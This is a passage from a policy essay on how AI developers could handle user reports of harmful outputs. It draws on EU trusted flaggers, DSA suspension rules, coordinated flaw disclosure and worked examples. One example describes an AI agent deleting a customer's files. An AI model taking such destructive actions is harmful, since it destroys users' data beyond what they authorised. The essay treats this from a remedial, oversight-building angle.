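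A 48-hour deadline leaves little time for research, so it should cover only items that need almost none, such as child sexual abuse material. A sexualised picture of a real person nearly qualifies. A reviewer can't tell from the picture whether the person consented, but the person can confirm in a signed statement that they didn't. The deadline applies only to deleting the item, and the company must still run a check before it changes the model.

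Staff can rank the remaining reports by how much harm an hour of checking is likely to prevent:

Priority = p × n × h ÷ t

Here p is the chance that the report is right, n the number of people the fault would affect, h the harm to each of them, and t the hours needed to check. Suppose someone reports that a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a minor politician. The report is 90% likely to be right, the fault would cost 10,000 readers one cent each, and checking takes six minutes. Its priority is $900 an hour. A report about dangerous medical advice is only 10% likely to be right, but the advice would do $100 of harm to each of 2,000 patients. If checking takes two hours, the report's priority is $10,000 an hour. Staff should therefore check the medical report first, even though it is probably wrong.

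Software security offers some evidence that ranking reports keeps large numbers of them manageable. The number of published software flaws recently grew by 45%, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%, according to The Next Web. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* also describes research in which the number of flaws needing urgent repair stayed flat. But AI developers rarely learn which answers hurt someone, whereas security teams can often see which flaws attackers are using.

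Giving priority to proven reporters makes better use of reviewers' time. If 80% of a poison-control centre's flags are correct, reviewing 100 of them uncovers 80 harmful outputs, compared with two from 100 of the public's flags. The company should still reserve some reviewers for the public, because ordinary users notice problems that experts don't look for.

The independent body should sample rejected flags as well as blocks. If it checks 300 random rejections and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rejections were wrong. But 1% of a million rejections is 10,000 valid flags, so the body should check more of the flags about serious harm.

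The DSA already requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly outside audits. KPMG found that 43% of the 2024/2025 audit reports gave a negative opinion on whether platforms told people about decisions promptly and explained how to challenge them. So auditors can criticise a company that pays them. But outside reviewers can't check what they never receive, as Appeals Centre Europe has found. An AI developer should therefore have to keep records of its decisions and hand over whichever records the independent body selects.

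### How trusted flaggers have performed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers". Under Article 22, a national regulator can appoint an organisation that has relevant expertise, works accurately and is independent of the platforms. Platforms still decide whether the material it reports is illegal, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The earliest appointment on the Commission's list dates from March 2024. By May 2026 there were more than 70 trusted flaggers, according to Digital Watch's *EU launches consultation on trusted flagger guidelines under the DSA*.

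Trusted flaggers account for a tiny share of what platforms remove. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared official data from eight large social networks for the second half of 2025. In their own reports, the networks attributed about 3,500 actions to trusted flaggers and 1.15 million to other people's notices.

The true number of actions prompted by trusted flaggers may be much higher. TikTok reported 120 such actions in those six months, but the French child-protection group e-Enfance counted 845 removals on TikTok from its own notices during 2025. YouTube reported 84 actions, and the EU's public database shows one.

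e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) shows how much results vary between platforms:

| Platform | e-Enfance's notices in 2025 | Share removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 55.5% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 23% |
| YouTube | 52 | 34.5% |

X replied to all 65 notices, so a high response rate doesn't mean a platform removes much. The type of material probably matters too, because X removed 74% of the posts HateAid reported, which were mostly hate speech, threats and insults. Platforms handled some of e-Enfance's notices within hours, but others took weeks or got no answer.

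Point de Contact, another French trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notices in 2025. Platforms removed 99.88% of the material it reported for child protection, according to Better Internet for Kids, but only 64% of the intimate images shared without consent (INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026)). One likely reason is that a reviewer can recognise child abuse in a picture but can't see whether an adult consented. If so, the signed statement in the design's 48-hour rule should help.

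The work is burdensome for the flaggers. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people from seven of these organisations. One had spent more than 200 hours on its application, and Meta's form accepted only 20 web addresses at a time. The interviews suggest that trusted status makes platforms act faster and more often, but the study did not compare these organisations with similar ones that lack the status.

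An AI version would need new kinds of flagger, since the EU's categories have no obvious place for bad medical advice. It would also need to pay them. Trusted flaggers may receive only negligible funding from platforms, and asking AI companies to pay them directly would threaten their independence. A regulator could instead collect a fee from large developers and distribute it without letting them choose who gets the money.

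### Suspension for misuse

Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to stop processing notices, for a reasonable time and after a warning, from people who often send clearly baseless ones. The same rule applies to baseless complaints about moderation decisions. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the suspensions that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. There were 1,654,304 for baseless complaints, about 92% of them at YouTube, and only 438 for baseless notices.

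Judging by the copyright record, abusive notices are probably more common than the 438 suspensions suggest. Platforms may find it easier to ignore a bad sender than to document the abuse. Suspension is also a weak deterrent for anyone who can open another account, though it should work better against a reputation-management firm that wants to keep its trusted status.

Suspending people for baseless complaints can also silence some who are right. Where platforms disclosed the outcome, they reversed 39% of the decisions that users complained about. So an AI developer should suspend people only for clear abuse, such as repeatedly submitting conversations that its records show never happened. It should still accept reports of immediate danger from a suspended person, because someone who has sent false reports can later become a victim.

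### Warning other developers

When researchers find a security flaw in software, they usually tell the company privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, aims to keep attackers from learning about a flaw before a fix is ready. AI tools are making this practice harder. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, allows at most 90 days of secrecy. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he warns that the process is "bursting at the seams" because so many reports are arriving.

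Stanley is also tempted to stop keeping flaws secret if researchers found them with AI, since other people could easily do the same. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and several internet address systems seem to agree, according to a later message in oss-security's discussion of the same name (2026). If other people independently find a flaw once every 30 days on average, the chance that someone else finds it is about 37% within 14 days and 95% within 90 days (1 − e^(−90/30)). Secrecy therefore protects users for a much shorter time when a flaw is easy to find.

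The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel describe would adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. Because models with similar training data or designs often share flaws, the center would pass each report to the affected model developers, app developers, hosting sites and government agencies. It would also set a date for publication, and developers could ask for more time to finish a repair. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researchers were discussing a pilot with possible partners in April 2025. FLARE-AI has since built part of the routing, but the evidence that coordinated disclosure works still comes from ordinary software.

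The period of secrecy should depend on who could use the information. If a prompt makes several models explain how to build a weapon, publishing it early would help attackers. Attackers gain little from learning that a chatbot gives bad advice about a medicine, but patients need to know. Once staff confirm the fault, the coordinator could immediately warn patients and tell other developers, who could then test their own models with the same questions.

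### Four flags from start to finish

Nobody has run this design, so the times below are estimates for a large developer with trained staff.

The person falsely accused of fraud sends a colleague's screenshot, along with their own town and employer. A reviewer asks the model about the person in 50 new conversations, so they don't need the original prompt. Suppose the model repeats the accusation in four of them, and the reviewer finds no conviction in the court records. The reviewer then adds a filter entry that blocks only this claim about this person. The work takes about an hour, and the person gets an answer within a week. The most likely mistake is confusing two people with the same name, which could hide a real conviction. If the accusation never reappears, the reviewer blocks nothing but keeps the report in case similar ones arrive.

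The person in the sexualised picture signs a statement that they did not consent. The company must delete the picture within 48 hours, but may be able to do so within a few hours because a reviewer needs only a few minutes. The same day, staff use a photograph of an adult who has agreed to the test to check whether the generator still makes that kind of edit. If it does, they switch the edit off for photographs of real people. The company will sometimes delete a picture because an impostor signed the statement, so whoever posted it can object. More often, it will miss copies on other sites, which need their own notices.

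The patient presses the report button in the health app. With the patient's permission, the app sends the whole conversation to its own developer and to the company that made the model. A reviewer sees a possible danger to life and consults a doctor that day. Staff put the patient's question to the model 300 times, confirm the fault and change the hidden instructions within two days. Retraining takes several more weeks. But if the bad advice appears only once in 1,000 answers, 300 trials have a 74% chance of missing it, so staff should also look for similar reports before they close the case. The repair can also go wrong, for instance if the chatbot starts telling people with severe allergic reactions to wait for an appointment.

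Staff first help the customer whose data the agent deleted. If there is a backup, they can probably restore the files within hours. They then investigate by reading the logs and repeating the task on a copy of the files, which takes a day or two. Within about a week, they can make the file system require the customer's approval for every deletion. Staff may blame the agent when the real cause was an ambiguous instruction. Customers may also get so many approval requests that they stop reading them, so the developer should measure how often people approve a deletion and then undo it. If other companies' agents use the same model, the coordinator warns those companies.

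### Objections to the design

Small developers may struggle with the cost. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers could find it harder than large companies to adopt machine-readable flaw reports. But much of the work depends on the number of users. If an app gives 100,000 answers a day and users flag one in 10,000, its developer receives ten flags a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours. Outside audits have high fixed costs, so they should be compulsory only for larger companies. The 48-hour rule should apply to companies of every size, because even a tiny one can run an app that makes fake nudes from people's photographs.

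Governments might use official flaggers to suppress lawful speech. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, warns in its *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) that these arrangements can reinforce "State coercion and private power". Article 22 requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of the state, and Ireland's central bank is a trusted flagger for scams and fraud. Critics in Germany call trusted flaggers "opinion police", according to heise online's *Digital Services Act: The Trusted Flagger system still has issues*. Governments can also put pressure on flaggers themselves. The United States, for example, has imposed sanctions on two HateAid activists.

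Priority only decides which flag a reviewer reads first, but a company may still hesitate to refuse a request from a state that can fine it. Public bodies therefore need stricter rules. They should get priority only on narrow subjects such as financial fraud, and never on political speech. The independent body should publish how many flags each public body sends and check a larger share of the resulting blocks. This would make quiet pressure easier to detect, but it wouldn't protect a company from a government willing to pressure it openly.

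Checking before blocking can also leave people in danger. In the earlier example, 100,000 patients a month asked about a medicine and 2% got a dangerous answer. During a two-day check, about 133 more patients would get that answer. Refusing all such questions for two days would protect them, but it would keep good answers from about 6,500 others. A reviewer who finds the flag credible could instead add a temporary warning not to stop the medicine without medical advice except in an emergency. The warning would disappear after three days unless staff confirmed the fault. Some patients would ignore it, so a refusal is still justified if the dangerous answer could kill many of them.

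Some people would rather rely on testing before release or lawsuits. Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that rules built around measurable risks are good at preventing crises but do too little to make AI a trustworthy source of information. Abiri considers the DSA a better model for that purpose and also discusses changing the laws that shield companies from liability.

More basically, testing can't find every rare fault. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 answers, a developer that tests 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it. A product that gives a billion answers a day will produce that fault 10,000 times a day, and some users will notice. Lawsuits can help after that, but many victims can't prove a loss, and a company that fears being sued has a reason not to investigate. Outside checks on rejected flags make it harder for the company to avoid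 learning about the fault.

Flagging is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could be catastrophic. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, its developer has to test for that before release, because the first valid flag could arrive after an attack.
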